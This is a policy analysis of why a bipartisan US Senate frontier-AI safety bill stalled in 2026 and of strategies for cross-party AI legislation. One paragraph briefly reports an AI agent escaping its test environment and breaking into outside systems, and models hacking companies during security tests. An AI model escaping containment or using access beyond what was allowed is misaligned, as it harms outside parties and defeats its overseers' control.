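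The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look far more united than it was. Cruz voted to delete his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no. According to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), Cruz told the Senate that his deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and blamed outside interests. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who favored a ban, called the final text "simply not workable" and wanted two committees to write a better one with industry. So the 99 included both senators who wanted to protect state laws and others who still hoped to override them, much as the 95 votes for the Byrd-Hagel resolution had included both supporters and opponents of a climate treaty. The deal that collapsed was between two Republicans, so party rivalry had little to do with it.

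President Trump tried next, with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. A president cannot void a state law by order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal bill that would.

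In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, the House draft with three years of preemption. Unlike the 2025 ban, it offered federal duties for frontier developers in return. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described it as the best chance so far for significant federal action, but noted that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it. Trahan said that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Speaker Mike Johnson promised to coordinate the wider discussion with the president.

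### How the Senate talks began

John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had moved a milder AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz, who had already written the Take It Down Act with Klobuchar, joined them on the new bill.

Cruz considered a markup of AI bills on July 29. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* quotes him as wanting to move only bills with "a real chance of passing into law," which for him meant bills with bipartisan agreement. He called off the markup, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

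That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a testing environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. People with knowledge of the negotiations said his resignation was the main motive for the September bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That probably overstates its role, since the three senators already had a bill to build on, but the resignation helps explain the sudden hurry.

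### September 2026, day by day

On September 9, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns on X about the talks. She was not one of the negotiators.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

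Reuters published the bill's main terms on September 11, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) summarizes them. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most capable models, made by companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and would override state AI laws.

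The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz described the bill's purpose more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

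On Sunday, September 13, Johnson said in a television interview that Congress should not smother American innovation. Trump wrote on Monday, the day of his "hoax" post, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

By Tuesday, September 15, Republican leaders sounded doubtful. Thune told reporters that the bill was the "right approach" but that he would have to see "if it gets any traction," Roll Call reported. John Barrasso of Wyoming, his deputy, did not expect a vote, given the tight schedule and other priorities. Cruz said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

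Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders the same day for a vote on their evaluation bill. In a letter that Solender obtained, they argued that recent attacks by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the threat to computer networks. Cantwell told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards and independent testing.

On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold 2026) quotes his view that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier rules than Republicans,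 but each party was split.

On September 29, in the Senate's last week before the midterms, Everett and Gold reported that the talks were at a standstill. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He added, "I'm frustrated by that."

Also on September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill for a federal AI safety board by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord the same day.

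### What the lame-duck session has done

The bill has remained stalled during the lame-duck session. It does not appear to have had a markup by early December, and Congress has not passed any other AI risk bill. Since the election, Democrats have mostly worked on plans for the next Congress.

AI safety legislation could pass as part of the annual defense bill. The House approved its version of that bill 216 to 212 in July. It includes a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department and protections for whistleblowers. Those provisions concern the Pentagon's own use of AI, so they would not replace the Senate bill.

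The last lame-duck session shows why supporters should not expect much. In December 2024, lawmakers hoped to add several AI bills to must-pass legislation, including one to write the federal AI Safety Institute into law. Axios (2024) reported that a few Republican senators, including Cruz, blocked the bills even though they had industry support and sponsors from both parties. Cruz considered the bills an extension of President Biden's approach, and he was about to become chair of the committee that would write any replacement.

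In December 2026, Cantwell is about to take over. Until January 3, Republicans need seven Democratic votes to end debate, and Democrats have reason to wait whether they want credit or stricter rules. The lame-duck session is therefore a weaker test of campaign motives than it would have been if the election had changed nothing.

### Five explanations

The short calendar explains why no AI law passed before November. The House planned to be away for six weeks, until after Election Day. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a weak one on electricity costs. But introducing a bill takes almost no floor time, so if Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had agreed on a text, they could have introduced it in September and told voters about it for five weeks. They had not done so by September 29, so either they had not finished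 the text or one of them did not want to be publicly associated with it.

The draft included preemption, which Cantwell had said she opposed. According to Roll Call, though, she objected to overriding state laws only if the federal standard was too weak. The privacy bill of 2022 died partly over the same question. Some Democrats might therefore have accepted preemption, depending on how strong the federal rules were.

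**Enforcement** was the point that the negotiators themselves had left open. Other bills show how much room there was to disagree.

| Proposal | Federal department involved | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | Commerce | The government, with review by a court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | The commerce secretary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Developers could not release a model without taking part in evaluation |
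| Lieu-Moran "kill switch" bill | Homeland Security | The developer, or the department by order |
| Kennedy "kill switch" bill | None | The developer |

The two "kill switch" bills have the same selling point but differ on which department would control the switch. Near-identical bills can be a sign of competition for credit, but a senator could reasonably support one of these and oppose the other. The choice also affects the senators' own power, because the Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department and would lose influence if the Energy Department ran the tests.

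Disagreements between Anthropic and the senators had also put a nearly finished agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. In June, Commerce had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. That episode gave Anthropic reason to worry about who would hold the new power and how freely they could use it.

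The effect of Trump's opposition is harder to assess. In Utah, a one-sentence White House memo was enough to stop a Republican's bill. No comparable instruction to the Senate is public. Thune and Cruz kept working on their bill after Trump's post, and Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties, not the president. But a Republican chair has good reason not to blame a Republican president five weeks before an election, so Cruz's explanation is weak evidence that Trump's opposition didn't matter.

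The White House also did not oppose every form of vetting for models. Lau and colleagues note that in July it was sharing draft safety standards with the companies, and that Bloomberg reported it was considering an independent regulator modeled on the one that polices stockbrokers. Trump may have cared more about keeping control of the subject than about avoiding rules.

**Credit before an election** is the remaining explanation. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, so they would have gotten most of the credit for a law. Democrats could have preferred to face voters with the issue unresolved, since most people disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But Klobuchar stayed in the talks, Blumenthal asked for a vote, and Trahan spent the month promoting a bill with a Republican partner. Mitt Romney and James Lankford said during the border deal that their own side wanted the problem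 more than the solution. Nobody involved in the AI bill appears to have said the same about their side.

The best argument that rivalry over credit stopped the bill concerns individual senators. Cantwell was the lead Democrat on the committee, but Klobuchar was negotiating with its chair. A law would have brought Cantwell little recognition, and she could expect to write her own bill if Democrats won the Senate. On October 7, eight days after the standstill became public, she released her own framework, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Still, she had earlier given the negotiators feedback, and she had also complained that the rules in the 2022 privacy bill were too weak. She may simply want stricter laws than most of her colleagues will accept.

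### Which evidence separates them

Two of the four signs of a fight over credit are hard to check here. Because nobody published the draft, outsiders cannot tell whether a senator rejected terms they had once accepted. Cruz's position did change after the presidency changed hands. In 2024 he opposed writing a voluntary testing institute into law, and in 2026 he negotiated over a power to block releases. But AI systems had broken into real companies in the meantime, which is a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

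The table shows whether each explanation would lead an observer to expect what happened.

| What happened | Credit | Preemption | Enforcement | Trump's opposition | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators from both parties were drafting together eight weeks before the election | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cantwell objected before Trump's post | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The senators had introduced no bill by September 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
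| The talks stopped within about two weeks of Trump's post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Congress had passed no AI risk law by early December | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The date of the standstill (fourth row) fits every explanation, so it is the least useful evidence, even though it is the fact most likely to make people suspect the election. The calendar is the weakest explanation overall. Rivalry between the parties fits the first row badly, because a party that wanted to run on the issue would not normally send a senior member to help settle it.

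The table doesn't separate preemption from enforcement, and the two may be parts of one problem. Democrats wanted stronger federal rules before they would give up state laws, and Republicans wanted industry to have a large role in setting those rules. The negotiators' statements suggest that enforcement came first, because they described it as unsettled when preemption was already in the draft.

Trump's opposition probably made that disagreement harder to resolve. A Republican who might have accepted government testing to get a law had less reason to do so once the president had said that no law was needed. If so, Cruz was right that the parties had not agreed, and the president was part of the reason. The evidence is limited, because most of what is known about the draft comes from a few anonymous aides and lobbyists who had their own reasons to describe the talks as they did.

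### Requests that are likely to fail

Warner's request on September 29 had almost no chance of producing a law before the election. His safety board bill had no Republican lead sponsor, one objection was enough to stop it, and the House planned to be away until November. Warner was also running for reelection, and a request that took a few minutes of the Senate's time could let him show that he had tried to pass an AI safety bill and that a Republican had stopped it.

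A consent request is position taking, in Mayhew's terms. It works like the vetoes that Gilmour studied but takes less effort, because a senator can make the request alone, while a Congress that wants to provoke a veto must first pass a bill through both chambers.

But the Senate passes many bills by the same procedure, including the Take It Down Act, so Warner's request does not prove bad faith. A senator who wants a law will usually look for a cosponsor in the other party, ask likely objectors what they need, and offer a revised text after an objection. Warner's later conduct would therefore be better evidence of his motive than the request. Cruz's objection is just as ambiguous. Committee chairs often object to bills that have not gone through their committees, and he was still hoping to move his own bill.

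Kennedy's plan shows that either party can use the tactic. He told Semafor that he did not know whether anyone would object and that his idea seemed the only practical one in the near term. His bill let the companies control the switch, so Republicans had little to oppose and Democrats had some reason to call it too weak. If a Democrat had objected, Republicans could have blamed Democrats for blocking AI safety.

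### Credit without a law

The accord let Trump avoid sharing credit with Congress. The Senate bill would have carried the names of Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, and he would have shared the credit with a Democrat after calling the danger a hoax. The accord was between the president and six companies, so it needed no Democratic votes.

That does not mean the White House made the accord to kill the bill. In June Trump ordered voluntary reviews of new models, and by July 1 his aides were in advanced talks with the companies about standards. The accord probably grew out of those talks, which were under way long before the Senate's rush in September. The signing fell on the day the Senate talks visibly failed, but White House officials could have chosen that day for many reasons.

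The accord could still weaken the case for a law. In the worked example of parties A and B, B had reason to block a bill once it expected a small enough share of the blame for an incident. Republicans may hope that pointing to the accord will keep their share small. But the accord is voluntary, so the companies can leave it and the next president can drop it. If one of the six companies had a serious failure, the accord would look like a reason that Congress did nothing.

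Some Republicans saw the administration's informal work as a start. Hawley welcomed it but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. Tillis, who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself. He said of the resulting rules, "We could codify some of them." On that view, voluntary standards would make a law easier to write, because companies would find it hard to argue that rules they had already accepted were unworkable.

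Trump does not seem to have gained much from the AI safety accord, since so few people based their vote on AI in November. Two weeks before signing it, he had also created a problem for himself, as he had with the Covid vaccine, by telling his supporters that the danger was invented.

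## What could keep AI risk legislation cross-partisan, and at what cost?

From January 2027, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote. A bill will still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax. AI safety advocates and political scientists have suggested several ways to keep such a bill from becoming one party's cause. Most would weaken the bill, anger some of its supporters or reduce the public pressure behind it.

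### Equal numbers of sponsors from each party

Sponsors from both parties are a quick sign to busy committee chairs that a bill could pass. In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) scored every member of Congress from 1973 to 2016 on how far the member's bills advanced, with an average score of 1, and compared the scores with the share of that member's cosponsors who came from the other party. When a member's share rose by about 19 percentage points, the score rose by 0.08 in the House and 0.06 in the Senate. The relationship held whether the majority was large or small, and did not weaken as the parties polarized.

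Scores peaked when a member's cosponsors were split about evenly between the parties, but most of the gain came before that point. By the study's House estimates, raising the other party's share of cosponsors from 10 to 30 percent adds about 0.22 to the score, and raising it from 30 to 50 percent adds only 0.07. The total number of cosponsors made no clear difference. Turning away extra Democrats to keep a list balanced therefore does a sponsor little harm, but it also helps little once a few Republicans have signed.

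These scores cover all of a member's bills, most of them minor, and a gain of 6 to 8 percent would not be enough to pass a major one. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party but has not reached the House floor. Harbridge-Yong also told Vanderbilt University, in *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023), that some legislators, particularly conservatives who want smaller government, benefit when nothing passes. They may include some of the Republicans whose votes an AI bill needs.

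The study found that members who cosponsor the other party's bills attract more cosponsors from that party to their own. The sponsors of the main joint AI bills had not cosponsored one another's bills, so Democrats who want Republican cosponsors in 2027 could start by cosponsoring Republican bills.

### Something for each side to claim

A package can give each party a part to take credit for. The Great American AI Act tried this by pairing federal duties with preemption. The duties had some force, since a developer that failed to report a hazard its auditors found would pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner.

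*The Flood*, Leicht's July 2026 essay on money in AI politics, explains why safety groups rejected the draft anyway. They believed a better deal would come as the public paid more attention. They had also built an alliance against preemption with labor unions, child safety groups and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models. One advertisement against Representative Lori Trahan ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and admits to bias, but the episode shows that a trade can bring the parties together and still divide the bill's own supporters.

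Republicans could claim credit for something other than preemption. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on it, proposed combining tighter controls on chip exports with mandatory audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). That combination would not preempt state laws. It would appeal more to Republicans who worry about China than to those who side with the industry. Trump might object, since his administration has approved some advanced chip sales to China. Such trades are also uncommon. In Curry and Lee's data, the majority party usually dropped what the minority disliked instead.

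### The annual defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, and members who dislike one provision rarely want to vote against the whole bill. An AI section in that bill needs no separate floor time, and few voters learn who wrote it, so there is little credit to fight over. As of mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), wanted the bill to include stronger rules for the Pentagon's own AI systems.

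Congress has also enacted a defense bill over Trump's veto. He vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies, and the override was the only one of his first term. The law included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal AI research. But Trump had already lost the election when he vetoed the bill, and two of the Republicans most involved in AI bills today, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, voted to uphold his veto.

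Rules for private companies are a less natural fit for a defense bill than rules for the Pentagon. Any of the committee leaders who negotiate the final text can keep a provision out, as Republican senators did with the testing institute in 2024. The House passed this year's bill by only four votes, so attaching an AI law to it no longer guarantees broad support.

### Messengers from the unexpected party

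A Republican who argues for AI rules may show other Republicans that support for them is not limited to Democrats. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 American adults discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Among people the chatbot agreed with, those whose chatbot posed as a member of the other party perceived a gap between the parties' positions about 19 percent smaller than those whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party. The difference in their warmth toward the two parties was also 11 percent smaller.

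People's own opinions moved little, and nearly all of the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least a month later. The Trump vaccine advertisement also changed behavior only slightly. Unexpected messengers need to surprise people to be effective, and many voters do not yet know where either party stands on AI, so a Republican who favors testing may not surprise them. Such messengers would probably help more after the issue had polarized, but party leaders would then be less willing to provide them.

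Leicht makes a different case for variety among advocates. To win 60 senators, a bill needs people who can explain it to national security conservatives, pro-technology moderates and the populist left. A handful of organizations with one message cannot do that, and opponents can more easily attack them as a single group.

### Independent experts

Scientists helped produce agreement on the ozone layer. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1988, under a Republican president, the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve a treaty limiting the chemicals responsible. Some AI safety advocates want to create evidence that is equally hard to dispute, through standard tests of models and a confidential database where companies would report incidents, as pilots and airlines do.

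Only a few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals, just as only a few develop frontier AI. But DuPont, the largest chemical maker among them, expected to sell substitutes, and AI companies have no substitute product. The science on climate change was also strong, but Republican voters still turned away from it.

Experts may be more useful carrying out a law than campaigning for one. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to IAPP. The FRONTIER Act, led by a Republican, takes the same approach. Politicians in both parties can accept it partly because an outside body, not a president, would make the technical judgment. But the government would still choose those bodies, and a new administration could choose different ones.

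### Keeping AI risk apart from other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for keeping AI safety separate from other causes. By the logic of issue ownership, Republicans will see a testing bill as Democratic if it also covers jobs, bias and data centers. One commenter objected that the left already includes many people who fear AI, and would include more if safety advocates joined it, while the right mostly wants industry and military strength.

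Legislation that addresses frontier AI risk separately from electricity bills and jobs loses supporters, because voters care more about those subjects than about frontier models, and the groups that organize around them supply most of the pressure on Congress. Democrats also have an electoral reason to combine the issues. In January 2026, 11 progressive groups urged Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to offer a plan that "breaks with Trump's deregulatory vision," according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An adviser to one House progressive said that many Democrats saw AI and affordability as winning issues.

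With separate bills, Democrats could campaign on data centers and still bring up a testing bill that does not mention data centers. But voters may not distinguish the two issues once the same politicians are promoting both.

### Working quietly

In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in the newsletter Slow Boring that Congress often passes bipartisan laws because the public is not watching, a pattern they called "Secret Congress". They reasoned that the minority party resists a popular, well-known bill because it expects passage to help the president, while legislators don't lose primaries over bills that voters have never heard of. Their examples include a 2015 rewrite of federal school policy and a 2020 law against money laundering.

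Two political scientists offered related evidence in *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, an episode of Grossmann's podcast. Mary Layton Atkinson told everyone in an experiment about the same Democratic education bill and the same Republican concerns, but described the dispute to some as a partisan brawl and to others as a search for compromise. People who read about a brawl were more likely to think lawmaking was broken. Across her studies, many people turned against bills whose contents they liked. She also found that important laws passed by slim majorities got five times as much coverage as those with broad support, so voters mostly see the fights. John Lovett found that coverage draws in members outside the leadership, each with a different version, and makes it harder for leaders to hold a majority together.

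Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* raises the obvious objection that uncontroversial bills may attract less attention. Some famous bills have also passed with both parties' votes. The $2.2 trillion CARES Act, which Claremont McKenna College lists among the successes Congress got credit for, passed the Senate 96 to 0 in March 2020. A year later, the American Rescue Plan got no Republican votes. Both were very public responses to the same pandemic, so attention alone cannot explain the difference. The presidency had passed from a Republican to a Democrat between the two votes.

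The Senate's AI talks show the limits of negotiating quietly. A nearly finished agreement stalled over enforcement in July, when hardly anyone was paying attention. By September 10, when Gold reported on the revived talks, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had proposed a new agency and criminal penalties for companies. Days later, some House Democrats publicly asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). This is the spiral Lovett describes, but the same public alarm had also revived the talks.

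Quiet negotiation also favors people who already have access to the negotiators. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate draft before the public could read it. Secrecy can itself start a fight. More than two dozen advocates on the left and right demanded the details of the White House's voluntary testing framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

### Would an AI disaster unite the parties?

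A serious AI incident would make it impossible to work on legislation quietly. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls disasters that suddenly put a problem on the agenda "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997), he found that they lead to new policy more readily when organized experts and advocates already have proposals.

Oil spill legislation is an encouraging example. For more than a decade Congress could not agree on a spill liability law, partly because the House and Senate disagreed over whether it should override state laws. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without a dissenting vote and let states keep stricter rules.

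The attacks of September 11, 2001, at first united the parties almost completely. Six weeks later, the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, passed the House 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1. The unity did not last, even on security. Democrats had proposed a Department of Homeland Security before President George W. Bush adopted the idea, but the two sides then fought over job protections for its workers, and Republicans used the dispute against Democratic senators in the 2002 midterms. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 9 in the lame-duck session, after Republicans had won control of the chamber.

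The 2008 financial crisis divided the parties much sooner. On September 29, five weeks before the election, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue for banks, with two-thirds of Republicans voting no. The House passed a revised version four days later. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation, got three Republican votes in each chamber.

Divided government does not explain the contrast between 2001 and 2008, since both crises came under it. The more likely reason is who was to blame. In 2001 the attackers were foreign, and neither party had ties to them. In 2008 Democrats blamed banks and deregulation, many Republicans blamed federal housing policy, and the remedy was either a bailout or new rules for a domestic industry. Two cases cannot prove this, since wars and recessions differ in many other ways.

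An AI incident could resemble either. If foreign hackers used a stolen model against American hospitals, members of both parties could support tighter security for models without blaming each other. If an American company's model caused the damage, Democrats would blame Trump's voluntary accord, and Republicans would have to defend or abandon it.

Early evidence that an incident can bring the parties together is mildly hopeful. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bipartisan "kill switch" bill within days of the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to The Framework (2026). But the damage was limited, so neither party had much of a record to defend. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outages increased worries about AI, while the administration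 insisted they were unrelated. People will not unite over an incident if they cannot agree that AI caused it.

### The case for a partisan law

Some advocates would rather have a strong law from one party than a weak one from two. They argue that compromise with the minority weakens bills, and that a modest law can hide disagreement that emerges when anyone proposes real enforcement. A party that owns an issue also has leaders who will spend floor time on it. Leicht disagrees with these advocates but summarizes their argument: Democrats will drive technology regulation, and no Democrat can win against labor and child safety groups.

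Some cross-party AI bills are strong on paper. Transformer titled its coverage of the Obernolte-Trahan draft *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official stop a model. But the sponsors of these bills have not yet had to win the last few votes needed to pass them.

Party-line laws can last, as the Affordable Care Act has. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers but still failed to repeal it, losing the Senate vote 49 to 51. Lovett points out that they agreed on getting rid of it but not on how. By then millions of people had health insurance through the law and would have noticed losing it.

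Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, but they did eliminate its penalty for going without insurance. The penalty imposed a duty and gave nobody a visible benefit, and an AI testing law would consist almost entirely of such duties. Other one-party policies have been easier to undo. Republicans cut back the 2022 climate law's tax credits within three years. In 2017 they also canceled the Federal Communications Commission's new privacy rules for internet providers, using a statute that lets Congress overturn recent regulations by simple majority. AI rules finished just before a change of power would run the same risk.

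A law passed with votes from both parties can still be repealed. Congress expanded Medicare by large bipartisan margins in 1988 and repealed most of the expansion the next year, after older people objected to the tax that paid for it. Cross-party support probably makes a law less likely to be repealed, but who benefits and who pays seem to matter at least as much.

Democrats also cannot enact a partisan law before January 2029, because Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, Giella reports. Even then, they would have to win the presidency, keep both chambers, and either reach 60 Senate seats or weaken the filibuster. If each of the three election results had an independent 70 percent chance, all three would happen about a third of the time. The real chance would be somewhat higher because the results tend to go the same way, but waiting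 would still risk harm from AI systems in the meantime.

Democrats may take that gamble anyway. Algara and Ryan, in *The Electoral Costs of Legislative Action*, theorize that House majorities in a strong electoral position worry less about public support and are more willing to pass partisan bills. House Democrats will have enough seats to pass an AI bill without Republican votes. It would then fail in the Senate or Trump would veto it, leaving Democrats mainly with a campaign issue.

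### What fits January 2027

Because Trump holds the veto for two years, a package is the most promising approach, provided it includes a part he can call his own. That part could be a federal standard that replaces some state rules, or a legal basis for the reviews he ordered in June. This conflicts with the advice in Slow Boring to keep presidents far away from a delicate bill. Trump has to sign this one, so the closest Democrats can come to following that advice is to settle the text with Republican senators before he is publicly asked to take a side. A select committee meant to keep a "constant spotlight" on AI would make that harder.

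Sponsors can take some steps toward cross-partisan support immediately. When they reintroduce their bills in January, getting a few Republican cosponsors on each would matter more than having equal numbers from both parties. They could also keep the frontier bill separate from their plans for jobs and data centers. They would lose little by doing so, since those plans don't need to pass on the same day.

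Independent experts would help with writing the tests, especially if the law kept the president's appointees from judging each model. Surprising messengers would help less, because voters do not yet know which positions to expect from whom. An incident could speed up legislation, but supporters cannot control when it happens or who gets blamed, so the useful way to prepare is to agree on a text in advance.

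If a separate bill stalls, the fiscal 2028 defense bill is the most likely way to pass AI risk legislation. Democratic chairs will write the defense bill during 2027, and Leicht expects a committee chair to try to keep a large AI bill out of it. If Trump vetoed it, at least 11 Republican senators would have to vote to override him, as most did when he vetoed the defense bill in his first term.
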